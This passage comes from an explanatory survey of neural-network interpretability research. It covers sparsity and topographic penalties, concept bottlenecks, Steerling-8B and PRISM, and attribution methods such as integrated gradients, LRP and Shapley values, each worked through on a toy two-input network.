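to the training loss, where the sum covers every pair of neighbours and wᵢ is the list of weights belonging to unit i. If h1 and h2 in the two-input network were neighbours, their incoming weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) would contribute 0² + 2² = 4.

Ranka and colleagues trained nine small vision transformers to sort photographs into 100 classes, three at each of three penalty strengths. They applied the penalty to the weights that carry each attention step's result back into the running sum. To measure the influence of each class's 16 most active units, they copied those units' activations from an image of that class into the network as it processed a different image, and recorded how much the class score changed. They then divided this change by the change from copying 16 random units. The ratio was 1.68 without the penalty and 2.79 with the strongest penalty, while accuracy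 fell from 61.2% to 59.6%.

Individual units did not become more selective. On a scale where 0 means that a unit responds equally to all classes and 1 means that it responds to only one, the average was 0.234 without the penalty and 0.236 with it. This may be because the formula gives no penalty to two neighbours that both have the weights (1, 1), even though each responds to both inputs. However, the scale might miss some improvements, since a unit that detects only stripes would score low if many classes have stripes.

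The result about influence is less secure than it appears. Ranka and colleagues describe the 16 units as topographic clusters, but they chose them by activity, not position. Without the penalty, these units were about as far apart as random ones, and the strongest penalty brought them only 6% closer together. The difference in influence is highly significant when each of the 60 combinations of class and network counts as a separate observation. But there were only three networks at each strength, and a test on the three averages gave p = 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The study also reports that a sparse autoencoder needed 11% fewer active features to describe the penalised networks. But its counts of more than 1,100 active features don't fit the limit of 32 stated in the method, and the networks' accuracy accounts for much of the variation in the counts. The safest reading is that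 the penalty concentrated influence in the most active units of these small networks without making those units any less polysemantic.

### How much accuracy does readability cost?

In 2020 Daniel Filan, an AI alignment researcher, proposed that before deploying an AI system, developers should understand it well enough to tell whether it could cause human extinction and whether it might try to. Filan hoped developers could train networks to be transparent with little or no loss of performance, but a commenter on the proposal disputed the evidence that this was possible.

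Filan pointed out that networks can still perform well when researchers confine their weights to a small random subspace of the possible settings. The commenter replied that simply using fewer units does not work, so the result shows that there are many good solutions but reveals little about whether they are readable. Filan also cited research showing that many different models perform about equally well on the same data, which is close to the reasoning behind tree regularisation. The commenter compared this to concluding that some NBA players must be short because there are many of them. A large group can lack a property if the selection process works against that property.

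The third piece of evidence was tree regularisation itself. The commenter objected that it seemed to work only on simple tasks, and gave figures for the one most typical of neural networks. In this task, a model listens to recorded speech and decides at each moment whether the speaker is producing a stop consonant, such as "b" or "g". According to the commenter, the neural network had an AUC of about 0.95 and the decision tree about 0.75. Wu and colleagues' results for the task include the following:

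| Model | AUC | Average path length |
|---|---|---|
| Network without a penalty | 0.96 | 69 |
| Decision tree trained directly on the data | 0.87 | 59 |
| Penalised network, λ = 10 | 0.93 | 47 |
| Penalised network, λ = 500 | 0.90 | 28 |
| Penalised network, λ = 800 | 0.75 | 23 |
| Penalised network, λ = 6,000 | 0.54 | 11 |

The figure for the network is about right, but the decision tree in these results scored 0.87. The 0.75 matches a strongly penalised network instead. The correction somewhat strengthens Filan's point, because the network with λ = 500 was more accurate than the decision tree and could be imitated by a tree only half as long.

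The objection still has force. Accuracy collapses just as the trees start to become short, and at an average of 11 questions the network is barely better than guessing. Even at 28 questions per decision, checking every decision by hand in an average recording, which contains 614 moments, would take more than 17,000 questions. Harder tasks are likely to need longer trees. A commenter on *One Way to Think About ML Transparency* expected any accurate tree for image classification to be large, with or without a penalty. Wu and colleagues left open how to apply the method to inputs such as pixels, which mean little individually.

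Filan and the commenter also disagreed about what kind of penalty to look for. Filan expected it to be easier to train for properties with simple mathematical definitions. The commenter accepted that such quantities are easier for a computer to calculate and reduce, but saw no reason why people would find the resulting networks easier to understand. Ranka and colleagues' experiment supports the commenter on this point, because their penalty fits on one line and individual units were no more selective after training with it.

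## Training with sparse weights or named concepts

A training penalty makes certain weights costly, but a network can still use them if they lower the ordinary loss by enough. Developers can instead forbid them, by minimising

L(θ) subject to θ ∈ A

where A is the set of permitted weights, such as all settings with at most k nonzero values. *A Taxonomy of Training-Time Interpretability*, an essay on building readability into networks, describes the trade-off. If the ordinary loss dominates, a network may satisfy a penalty on easy inputs and ignore it on hard ones, which a hard constraint prevents. In return, developers may find out only after training how much performance the constraint has cost.

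Hard constraints also count as regularisation here, because they fit the formula L(θ) + λΩ(θ) if Ω is zero for permitted weights and infinite for all others. A layer of named concepts fits the formula less well, because it changes which weights exist as well as their values. But developers usually train such a layer with extra loss terms, which are ordinary penalties.

The one-unit replacement for the two-input network shows one advantage of limiting the number of nonzero weights (the L0 norm) over using an L1 penalty. It computes y = ReLU(x1 + 3·x2) with weights 1, 3 and 1, so its L1 penalty is 5. Halving the two input weights and doubling the output weight gives 0.5, 1.5 and 2, which lowers the penalty to 4, but every output stays the same and the network is no easier to read. The L0 norm is 3 in both versions.

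### Forcing most weights to zero

For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the rest to zero. Suppose a step leaves the output weights of the two-input network at 1.9 and −0.6, and only one can be nonzero. The −0.6 becomes zero, and the network outputs 1.9·h1. The zeroed weight still has a gradient, so it can return if a later step makes it larger in absolute value than the other.

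Training began with a *dense* network, in which almost all weights are nonzero, and the limit on nonzero weights tightened over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 stayed nonzero. Gao and colleagues expected sparsity to help because each unit can then read from and write to only a few channels of the transformer's running sum, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many channels. They also tried a smooth approximation of the L0 norm as an ordinary penalty. On a toy language task, the penalty gave a slightly higher loss than the limit did at every level of sparsity. Strong penalties often switched off all the weights, which stopped the network from learning, until the researchers set a minimum value for the penalty.

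To measure readability, they wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task they searched for a *circuit*, the smallest part of the model that can still do the task. A circuit's nodes are single units, single attention channels, or places where a block reads from or writes to the running sum, and its edges are the nonzero weights between nodes. An optimiser chose which nodes to keep, balancing the number of nodes against the loss on the task. The target loss was 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token.

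*Mean ablation* fixes the output of each discarded node at its average activation over the training data. If the training data for the two-input network were just (3, 1) and (1, 3), h2 would be 2 and 0, with an average of 1. Mean-ablating h2 would then give y = 2·h1 − 1, which is 7 on both inputs instead of 6 and 8. The circuit can leave out h2 if the task is to say whether y is above 5, since the answers stay right, but it needs h2 if the task is to tell the two inputs apart.

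The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller, on average, than those in dense models with about the same loss on ordinary code. Deleting only a circuit's nodes severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. Making the weights sparser at a fixed model size produced smaller circuits but a less capable model. Widening the model without adding nonzero weights made the circuits smaller and the model more capable.

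### Two circuits small enough to follow

One of the 20 tasks is to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Gao and colleagues found a circuit for this with 12 nodes and 9 edges. It relies on an attention *head*, a part of an attention step that computes a query, a key and a value at each position. The head compares the query at the current position with the keys at earlier positions, and the better the match, the more of that position's value it copies. The circuit works as follows:

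1. In the first block, one MLP unit is positive for either kind of opening quote. Another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
2. In a later block, the unit that detects any quote supplies the key. The query at the end of the string is always positive, so the head picks out the opening quote and ignores the text in between.
3. The unit that distinguishes the two kinds supplies the value. The head copies its sign to the end of the string, which raises the score of the matching closing quote.

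The circuit's two units and two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, 32 of which play no part in this task, so the descriptions above may be incomplete on other text. When the researchers checked the nodes on all kinds of training data, only some kept exactly one meaning.

Another circuit determines whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two. A value channel is active at every opening bracket, and a head averages this channel over all the tokens so far. A later head adds to the score for two brackets if the average is above a threshold. Suppose the channel is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.15. After ten tokens, a flat list has an average of 0.1 and a nested list has 0.2, so only the nested list is above the threshold. After twenty tokens, the nested list's average has also fallen to 0.1, and the circuit treats it as flat.

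Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that the complete model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. They also made it close a flat list with two brackets by adding a comment containing unmatched opening brackets. Dense models of similar ability failed on long lists too. These predictions are better evidence for the account of the mechanism than the circuit's small size, because they concern the complete model on inputs that weren't used to find the circuit. If the account were mistaken, it would have been unlikely to lead to the correct prediction about long lists.

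However, the examples are favourable, because the researchers chose all three circuits for their apparent simplicity. They spent about a day interpreting each one. For the bracket counter, they also removed redundant parts by hand and rescaled others to compensate. The counter's six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the model, and the researchers doubted that anyone could trace the circuit without already knowing the task. They could only partly explain the third circuit, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string.

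### When pruning finds the wrong circuit

A search for the smallest circuit that does a task may find one that the model does not use. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the main experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again tended to have smaller circuits, although the advantage was weak on one of the three tasks. Drori then compared the circuits with the models they came from.

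In one task, the model completes sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him" or "her". The correct pronoun matches the first name. In all the examples Drori used for pruning, the two people had opposite genders, so choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name worked just as well. The full model was right 89% of the time on such sentences and 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it can't have relied on this rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starts, and 77 of the resulting circuits reached the target loss. Many of these used the second name instead of the first and failed almost completely when the genders matched.

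Pruning could even find circuits for nonsense tasks. Drori changed a pronoun task so that the right next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with more than 95% accuracy, while the real task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss. Some nodes also changed meaning, including one that was positive for male names in the complete model but negative for female names in the circuit.

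A commenter on the post who had seen similar problems suggested a cause. In a large network, a search can choose nodes to remove whose effects cancel in just the way needed to produce the right answer. The commenter proposed letting an adversary choose which of the discarded nodes to switch off so as to maximise the loss. A circuit that contains the real mechanism should keep working whichever nodes the adversary chooses.

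Drori concluded that the pruning method was flawed, which leaves open whether weight-sparse training itself is promising. Drori had set discarded nodes to zero instead of their average because this usually gave smaller circuits. Drori later thought that using the average, known as mean ablation, might have been more faithful, though the circuits would have been larger, at about 100 nodes. Gao and colleagues had defended mean ablation by arguing that unnatural activations should harm performance much more often than they help it. The nonsense circuit shows that a search can find cases where they help, at least when it sets nodes to zero. It does not undermine the bracket counter, whose predictions held in the complete model.

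### Explaining single weights and single units

Researchers can avoid pruning by studying one weight at a time on ordinary text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set a single weight to zero and recorded where in the text the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote short Python functions to describe those places, for example "the current word is 'import' or 'from'".

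To test a function, they restored the weight only where the function was true, then only where it was false, and measured how much of the increase in loss each restoration reversed. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0004. If restoring it where the function is true recovers 0.00036 and restoring it everywhere else recovers 0.00004, the shares are 90% and 10%. An explanation passed if the first share was at least 75%, the second was at most 25%, and the function was true at no more than half of all positions. The last condition rules out descriptions that cover nearly everything. The table shows how many weights had an explanation that passed reliably on ten samples of new text.

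| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable explanation |
|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues | 15.0% |
| Sparse model from Drori | 9.6% |
| Dense model from Drori | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a small dense language model | 0.4% |

Changing the language model that writes the functions moved the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points, but the order of the four models stayed the same. The method also revealed structure inside single units. One unit in the code model responded to numbers, and its nine incoming weights had separate explanations, several of which concerned numbers with one, two or three digits. But most nonzero weights remain unexplained even in the best model, perhaps partly because the functions can test nearby words but not, for instance, whether a phrase refers to a person. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also acknowledge that this kind of explanation covers only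 when a weight matters, not what it computes.

Activation sparsity makes each feature active only occasionally, whereas weight sparsity removes connections between features, according to *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a post from the weight-sparse project. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limited activations in *Sparse Transformer*. Each MLP layer in their main model has 8,192 units, and only the 8 most active can pass on a value at each token.

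GPT-4o-mini was used to score 100 randomly chosen units. For each unit, it read text that strongly activated the unit, wrote a description, and used the description to sort 20 new examples into those that activated the unit and those that did not. Random guessing would score 0.5. The sparse model scored 0.866, against 0.605 for a dense model with the same loss. A dense model with as many units as the sparse one scored 0.667, so most of the gain comes from sparsity rather than width. The active examples were weighted towards strong responses, so a unit could score well and still have a different function when it responds weakly.

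Korznikov and colleagues also looked for circuits behind 15 individual predictions. For 14 of them, they found a circuit of at most 50 units that gave the predicted word at least 95% of its original probability, with a median of 12 units. They then trained a dense layer of 1,024 units to imitate one of the sparse layers. Each dense unit drew most of its activity from about 150 sparse units, and one combined body parts, time expressions and two other unrelated patterns. This is direct evidence that compressing a layer into fewer units can produce polysemantic ones. But the models have five layers and learned from short children's stories, so they contain little abstract knowledge that would be hard to represent in single units.

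### Making predictions through named concepts

Sparse training leaves people to work out what each part of the network represents. In a *concept bottleneck model*, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, developers choose the meanings in advance. They might list properties of birds, such as "has a hooked beak", then train a network to predict these properties from a photograph and to predict the species from the properties alone:

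x → c → y

Training uses one loss for the concepts c and another for the answer y, so each example needs concept labels as well as the right answer.

The middle layer of the two-input network can serve as a bottleneck if h1 is named "total" and h2 is named "lead" (the amount by which x1 exceeds x2). At (3, 1), the total contributes 2·4 = 8 and the lead contributes −2, so the output is 6. If an expert corrected the total from 4 to 5, the output would rise to 8.

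These labels are trustworthy only if the concept values carry no other information. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) defines *leakage* as information about the answer that passes through the concept layer but is absent from the concept labels. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) explains that this can happen when the layer contains probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. For example, a network might give "hooked beak" a probability of 0.91 for hawks and 0.93 for eagles. Both mean yes, but the final step could use the difference to tell the birds apart. Some models also have a bypass, which lets the final step use information about the input that does not pass through the concepts.

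One test for leakage is to retrain the model with shuffled concepts. If predictions depend on what the concepts mean, accuracy should fall to chance (10% for ten classes). Another test replaces the model's concept predictions with the correct values, which should not make the answers worse. The model in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* showed no sign of leakage in either test. However, leakage tends to be worse on complex tasks. According to *Concept Flow Models* (2026), these tasks need more concepts, which give information more ways to leak. The paper's remedy is to arrange concepts in a hierarchy so that each prediction uses only a few of them.

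### Steerling-8B

Language models need a very long list of concepts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters (weights and biases) and more than 33,000 named concepts. The company Guide Labs developed the model and published the work in August 2026. No suitable list existed, so the team divided 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages and used a language model to tag each one. They grouped and merged about 500 million tags into concepts, which range from broad subjects to tones such as sarcasm. They trained another model to label more than a trillion tokens of training text.

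The concept layer sits between the transformer and the output. It splits the score of each possible token y into a sum:

ℓ(y) = Σ φ_c(y) + ρ(y)

Here φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c, and ρ(y) is the *residual*, the part of the score that no concept accounts for. The layer includes a residual because a fixed list of concepts can't capture everything in a text. Because the layer is additive, a user can calculate exactly how much the score will change if a concept becomes stronger or weaker.

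The contributions can sum exactly to the output even when the named concepts explain nothing. If "total" were the only named concept in the two-input network, the output of 6 at (3, 1) would be the sum of 8 from the total and −2 from the residual. Training could also produce a version in which the total contributes 0 and the residual contributes all 6. Madsen and colleagues call this "residual domination" and add loss terms to discourage it. Other loss terms push each concept's value to match its labels, which should reduce leakage.

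Even with a small residual, the sum explains only the last step. The concept layer has about 4% of the model's parameters, and the sum does not show how the other 96% produced the concept values. Madsen and colleagues explicitly acknowledge this limit. They promise answers to specific questions, such as which concepts contributed to a token, but do not claim that people can understand the entire model.

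To measure how much the concept layer reduces performance, they trained models with and without it across a thousandfold range of computing power. They report that the layer lowered performance by a small amount that did not grow with scale. The full-size Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark scores of similar open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This gap is a poor estimate of the layer's effect, since less training would lower the scores anyway. The paired runs are better evidence, but they don't reach the scale of leading models.

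The researchers also report that interpretability improves with scale, but this finding depends on how they measured it. They used four measures: how accurately the model predicts concepts, how well it separates named from unnamed content, how much of the prediction passes through concepts instead of the residual, and how closely each concept's internal vector matches its label. Guide Labs chose these measures and wrote the definition of interpretability behind them. Some of the measures are close to what the extra loss terms reward, and more computing power usually helps a network do better on its training objectives. The results show that larger models met these objectives better, but they don't show that people understood those models better.

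When checking the concept labels against passages, the team counted a score of 2 out of 5 as a success, meaning the concept was at least minimally present. A language model did most of the scoring, although people gave slightly higher scores on matched samples. Madsen and colleagues agree that a language model can't establish whether a concept makes sense to people, and they ran a separate human study to test this. A stronger test would be for outsiders to use the concepts to predict how the model behaves on new text, as the bracket counter's circuit allowed.

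### Prototypes instead of names

Developers can also link predictions to training examples. The 2019 image classifier ProtoPNet compares a picture with learned *prototypes* and bases its answer on the similarities. During training, each prototype moves to the nearest training example, so people can see what the network compares the picture with.

Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, adapted the idea to text in a model called PRISM, with contributions from Guide Labs. PRISM compares the transformer's final internal state, z, with a bank of prototypes p and keeps the few that match best:

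z = Σ aᵢpᵢ + r

Here aᵢ is the similarity to prototype i, and r is the residual. The output weights turn each term into scores for the next token. At sizes from 130 million to 1.6 billion parameters, the models' average accuracy was at most 2.5 percentage points below that of matched dense models.

The equation alone gives no reason to trust the prototypes, because the residual r is whatever remains after subtracting them, so the sum would be exact even if they were random. Their reliability depends on how small r is and how closely they resemble real text, and the training loss has terms for both. The average similarity between prototypes and their closest real contexts was usually above 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match. But each prototype represents the centre of a group of contexts instead of one example, and Ley and colleagues used another language model to name the prototypes after training.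 Those names are post hoc interpretations and need the same checks as labels for units in an ordinary network.

### Does training for readability make a reading correct?

Madsen and colleagues argue that explanations of ordinary networks are unreliable because nothing in training makes them valid. Training a network to be readable can enforce only the properties its developers specified, such as a small number of weights or an additive output, so people can still describe the resulting network incorrectly.

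A zero weight proves, without an experiment, that one node has no direct effect on another. With an additive concept layer, the effect of changing a concept's value is also certain, but what that value represents is not. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also encodes hidden information about gender. Strengthening it would change the output by exactly the predicted amount, but a user who trusted the label would misunderstand what had changed.

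Measures of readability can improve without any gain in understanding. Drori's switch to zero ablation made circuits smaller but may have made them less faithful. *A Taxonomy of Training-Time Interpretability* warns that a unit could look perfectly specialised because it responds to exactly one type of token, even if that token is arbitrary and reveals nothing about the model. Gao and colleagues accept that circuit size is "only a proxy for interpretability", which is why they also interpreted circuits by hand.

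They also accept that their circuits fail a stricter test called causal scrubbing. This test replaces the activations of supposedly irrelevant nodes with values from random other inputs, instead of fixing them at an average, and swaps activations that the explanation treats as equivalent. If the explanation is right, neither change should affect performance. The best argument for training networks to be readable is that it makes such tests easier to run and explanations more likely to pass them, as the results for single weights suggest.

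### What it costs at scale

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because AI chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights break up the blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the circuits for block multiplication can do about 16 times as many operations per second as the general-purpose ones. Gao and colleagues expect that better software could narrow the gap but that unstructured sparsity will never be as efficient as dense multiplication. A year later, in November 2026, Barez and colleagues still described it as difficult to keep such models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters.

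Gao and colleagues do not propose to train leading models this way. They hope to build sparse models as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and to learn which circuit patterns to look for in larger dense ones. They also suggest training a sparse model to match a dense one only on a narrow but important set of behaviours, such as deception. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) names two ways around the inefficiency of sparse training: extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models and finding more efficient ways to train for interpretability. *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* describes the need to train new models as a downside that the team accepts because the resulting circuits are so clean.

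Limiting activations may require a smaller increase in model size. Korznikov and colleagues estimated from 35 small models that reducing the number of active units per layer from 64 to 8 while keeping the loss the same requires about 2.3 times as many units in total. They have not tested this in models with more than five layers.

Steerling-8B and PRISM add much less overhead than sparse weights because they constrain less of the network. Weight sparsity restricts nearly every matrix, and so simplifies the computation from the input onwards. Steerling-8B and PRISM add a readable stage near the output and leave most of the transformer dense. Their results show that developers can make the final step of a prediction readable with little overhead, but making the preceding steps readable still adds a very large overhead.

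## How attribution methods score the inputs

Most attribution methods score part of an input by comparing the network's output on that input with its output on another, which may be almost identical or have a part missing. Many methods need a *baseline*, an input that represents the absence of content, such as a black image. For the two-input network, the natural baseline is (0, 0), where the output is 0. At (3, 1) the output is 6, and four common methods give four different pairs of scores for x1 and x2.

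### Gradients

Simonyan and colleagues justified their saliency maps by pointing out that, close to a given image I₀, a class score S behaves almost like a weighted sum of the pixels:

S(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w is the gradient ∂S/∂I at I₀

If a pixel has three colour channels, the map shows the largest of the three absolute values of w. A small change to one of the highest-scoring pixels affects the class score more than the same change to a lower-scoring pixel.

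At (3, 1), the gradient of the two-input network is (1, 3), so raising the output by 1 would take an increase of 1 in x1 but only 1/3 in x2. The gradient measures how the output changes right next to (3, 1), so it needs no baseline, but it also doesn't show what the output would be without x1 or x2.

Gradient maps of photographs usually look noisy. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suggested that the gradient fluctuates sharply over changes too small for a person to see. They altered a photograph so slightly that it looked the same and the network still classified it correctly, yet the gradient at a single pixel changed a great deal. Their remedy was to average the gradient M over n copies of the image with random noise added:

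SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + noise)

SmoothGrad adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each copy of the image. The paper reports that, judged by eye, a σ of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well and that using more than 50 copies made little further difference.

In the two-input network, the gradient jumps from (1, 3) to (2, 2) where x2 overtakes x1. With a σ of 1, SmoothGrad gives about (1.5, 2.5) on both sides of the jump, at (2.1, 2) and (2, 2.1). Further from the jump, at (3, 1), it gives about (1.1, 2.9). The scores describe the average slope in a neighbourhood whose size the researcher chooses. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a mathematical taxonomy of attribution methods, explains that this average is exactly the gradient of a blurred version of the network. This isn't true of some versions of SmoothGrad, which average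 the absolute values of the gradients.

*Guided backpropagation* changes the gradient calculation itself. The calculation works backwards from the output, and a ReLU normally blocks the signal if its unit was inactive on the forward pass. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) also blocked negative signals, which come from units that lower the output. This produced much sharper pictures. In the two-input network, the signal is 2 at h1 and −1 at h2. Guided backpropagation blocks the −1, so x1 and x2 both score 2. These are the gradients the network would have without h2, even though h2 lowers the output by 2.

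Springenberg and colleagues point out that the result is not a true gradient. It depends both on the function a network computes and on how the network computes it. The one-unit network ReLU(x1 + 3·x2) gives the same outputs everywhere near (3, 1), but its guided scores are 1 and 3.

### Averaging the gradient along a path

A gradient measures how fast the output changes as an input changes. Multiplying the gradient by the input's value estimates that input's contribution, which at (3, 1) is 1·3 = 3 for x1 and 3·1 = 3 for x2. Smilkov and colleagues warn that if black pixels in an image have the value 0, they always score zero, so the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background.

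The estimate also fails when the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though the output would be 0 instead of 1 if x were 0. Their solution, *integrated gradients*, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x, then multiplies by the distance:

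IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In this example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. The average gradient is 0.5, so the score is 2·0.5 = 1, which equals the whole change in the output.

On the line from (0, 0) to (3, 1), x1 is larger than x2, so the gradient of the two-input network is (1, 3) all the way. The score is 3·1 = 3 for x1 and 1·3 = 3 for x2. In larger networks the gradient varies along the line, and a computer approximates the integral by adding up gradients at 20 to 300 points.

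Sundararajan and colleagues could not find an experiment that separated the faults of an attribution method from those of the network it was explaining. They therefore argued from axioms, properties that any good method should have:

- *Completeness*: the scores add up to the difference between the output on the input and the output on the baseline.
- *Sensitivity*: if the input and the baseline differ in only one part and the outputs differ, that part has a nonzero score. A part that the output never depends on has a score of zero.
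- *Implementation invariance*: two networks that give the same output for every possible input get the same scores.

Integrated gradients satisfy completeness, sensitivity and implementation invariance. Completeness holds because each small step along the line changes the output by the sum of the inputs' separate effects, and these changes add up to the total change. Implementation invariance holds because the gradient depends only on the function the network computes. The plain gradient violates sensitivity, as the levelled-off example shows. So does guided backpropagation, which can give a zero score to an input that only lowers the output.

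A curved path would also satisfy these axioms. Sundararajan and colleagues choose the straight line because it is the only path that always gives equal scores to two interchangeable inputs with equal values.

### Passing the output backwards

*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) divides the output among the units of the last hidden layer, then divides each unit's share among the units that feed into it, and continues down to the input. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, call the shares *relevance* and require their total to stay the same in every layer. The share that unit k passes down to unit i is proportional to what i contributed to k's weighted sum:

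R(i←k) = R(k) · aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

Here aᵢ is the activation of unit i and wᵢₖ is the weight from i to k. In practice researchers add a small constant, ε, to keep the denominator away from zero. For the two-input network at (3, 1), the calculation starts with a relevance of 6:

1. The output is 8 − 2, so h1 receives 8 and h2 receives −2.
2. The sum inside h1 is 3 + 1, so three quarters of its 8 goes to x1 and a quarter to x2. They receive 6 and 2.
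3. The sum inside h2 is 3 − 1, so x1 receives −2·(3/2) = −3 and x2 receives −2·(−1/2) = 1.

The totals are 3 for x1 and 3 for x2, the same as the gradient multiplied by the input. Sarpong and Commey cite a proof that the two methods always give the same scores in ReLU networks without biases, if every layer uses the formula above.

LRP has no explicit baseline. Bach and colleagues wanted to measure contributions relative to the point where a classifier is undecided, which in their set-up is an output of zero. They define LRP as a set of constraints that many formulas can satisfy, including some that give poor scores. For example, a formula could divide relevance according to the absolute size of each contribution. In the two-input network, h1 would then receive 4.8 and h2 would receive 1.2. The scores still add up to 6, but h2's is positive even though h2 lowers the output.

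Biases can make the scores depend on the implementation. Sundararajan and colleagues compare these two networks:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

f and g give the same output for every input, and at (3, 1) that output is 1. If no relevance goes to the biases, LRP gives (1.5, −0.5) for f and (2, −1) for g. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline give (1.5, −0.5) for both. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists LRP among the methods that fail implementation invariance. Sarpong and Commey consider LRP invariant under standard rules in certain architectures. This holds for ReLU networks without biases, where the scores reduce to gradient times input, but most networks have biases.

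### Activation maps

Class activation mapping (CAM) scores positions in the last convolutional layer instead of pixels. It works for networks that average each channel of that layer over all positions and then compute the class score as a weighted sum of the averages. If Aₖ(i, j) is the activation of channel k at position (i, j), and wₖ is the channel's weight in the class score, then

CAM(i, j) = Σₖ wₖAₖ(i, j)

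Suppose two such channels have weights of 2 and −1. A position where their activations are 4 and 2 gets a score of 2·4 − 2 = 6, and a position where they are 1 and 3 gets a score of 2·1 − 3 = −1. The class score is the average of these position scores plus any bias, so the map shows exactly how each position contributed to this last step.

*Grad-CAM* extends the idea to convolutional networks that have no averaging step. Their later layers provide no single weight for each channel, so Grad-CAM uses a gradient in its place:

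Grad-CAM(i, j) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ(i, j))

Here αₖ is the gradient of the class score with respect to channel k, averaged over all positions. The ReLU removes negative scores, so the position that scored −1 becomes 0 and the map shows only evidence for the class.

Grad-CAM averages each channel's gradients over all positions, which can hide how individual positions affect the class score. If a channel has an activation of 4 at two positions, with gradients of 1 and −1, the average gradient is 0. Grad-CAM therefore scores both positions 0, although one raised the class score and the other lowered it. A variant called HiResCAM multiplies each activation by the gradient at its own position, which gives 4 and −4.

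All these methods implicitly use a baseline of no activity in the layer, which may differ from the layer's response to a black image. Software enlarges the map to cover the photograph, but if the layer has 14 by 14 positions, the map contains only 196 separate scores, however detailed the photograph. Activation maps can therefore show roughly where the evidence for a class was, but not which pixels provided it.

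### Removing parts of the input

Researchers can also remove part of an input and run the network again. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus did this by covering portions of a photograph to see which were important for its classification. The *occlusion* score of part p is

φₚ = f(x) − f(x with p replaced by a reference value)

Replacing x1 with 0 in the two-input network changes the input to (0, 1) and the output to 2, so x1 scores 6 − 2 = 4. Replacing x2 with 0 changes the input to (3, 0) and the output to 3, so x2 scores 6 − 3 = 3. The scores add up to 7, which is more than the original output of 6.

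LIME removes many different combinations of parts and fits a simple model g to the results:

minimise Σ π(z)·(f(x masked by z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

The mask z shows which parts are present, the weight π(z) is larger for copies more similar to the original, and Ω keeps g simple. If g is linear, its coefficients are the scores, which depend on how the researcher defines similarity. The two-input network has four possible copies, with outputs of 6 (nothing removed), 3 (only x1 left), 2 (only x2 left) and 0 (both removed). Without the simplicity penalty, and with all four copies weighted equally, the best fit has coefficients of 3.5 for x1 and 2.5 for x2. If the copy with both inputs removed has zero weight, a linear model can match the other three exactly, with coefficients of 4 and 3.

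*Shapley values* come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. The score of part i is its average contribution when parts join one at a time, over every possible order:

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|!(d − |S| − 1)!/d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here d is the number of parts, S runs over every group of parts that excludes i, and v(S) is the output when only the parts in S are present. The fraction is the probability that exactly the parts in S come before i in a random order.

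Two inputs can be added in two orders. Adding x1 first raises the output from 0 to 3, and adding x2 then raises it to 6. Adding x2 first raises the output from 0 to 2, and adding x1 then raises it to 6. On average, x1 contributes (3 + 4)/2 = 3.5 and x2 contributes (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5.

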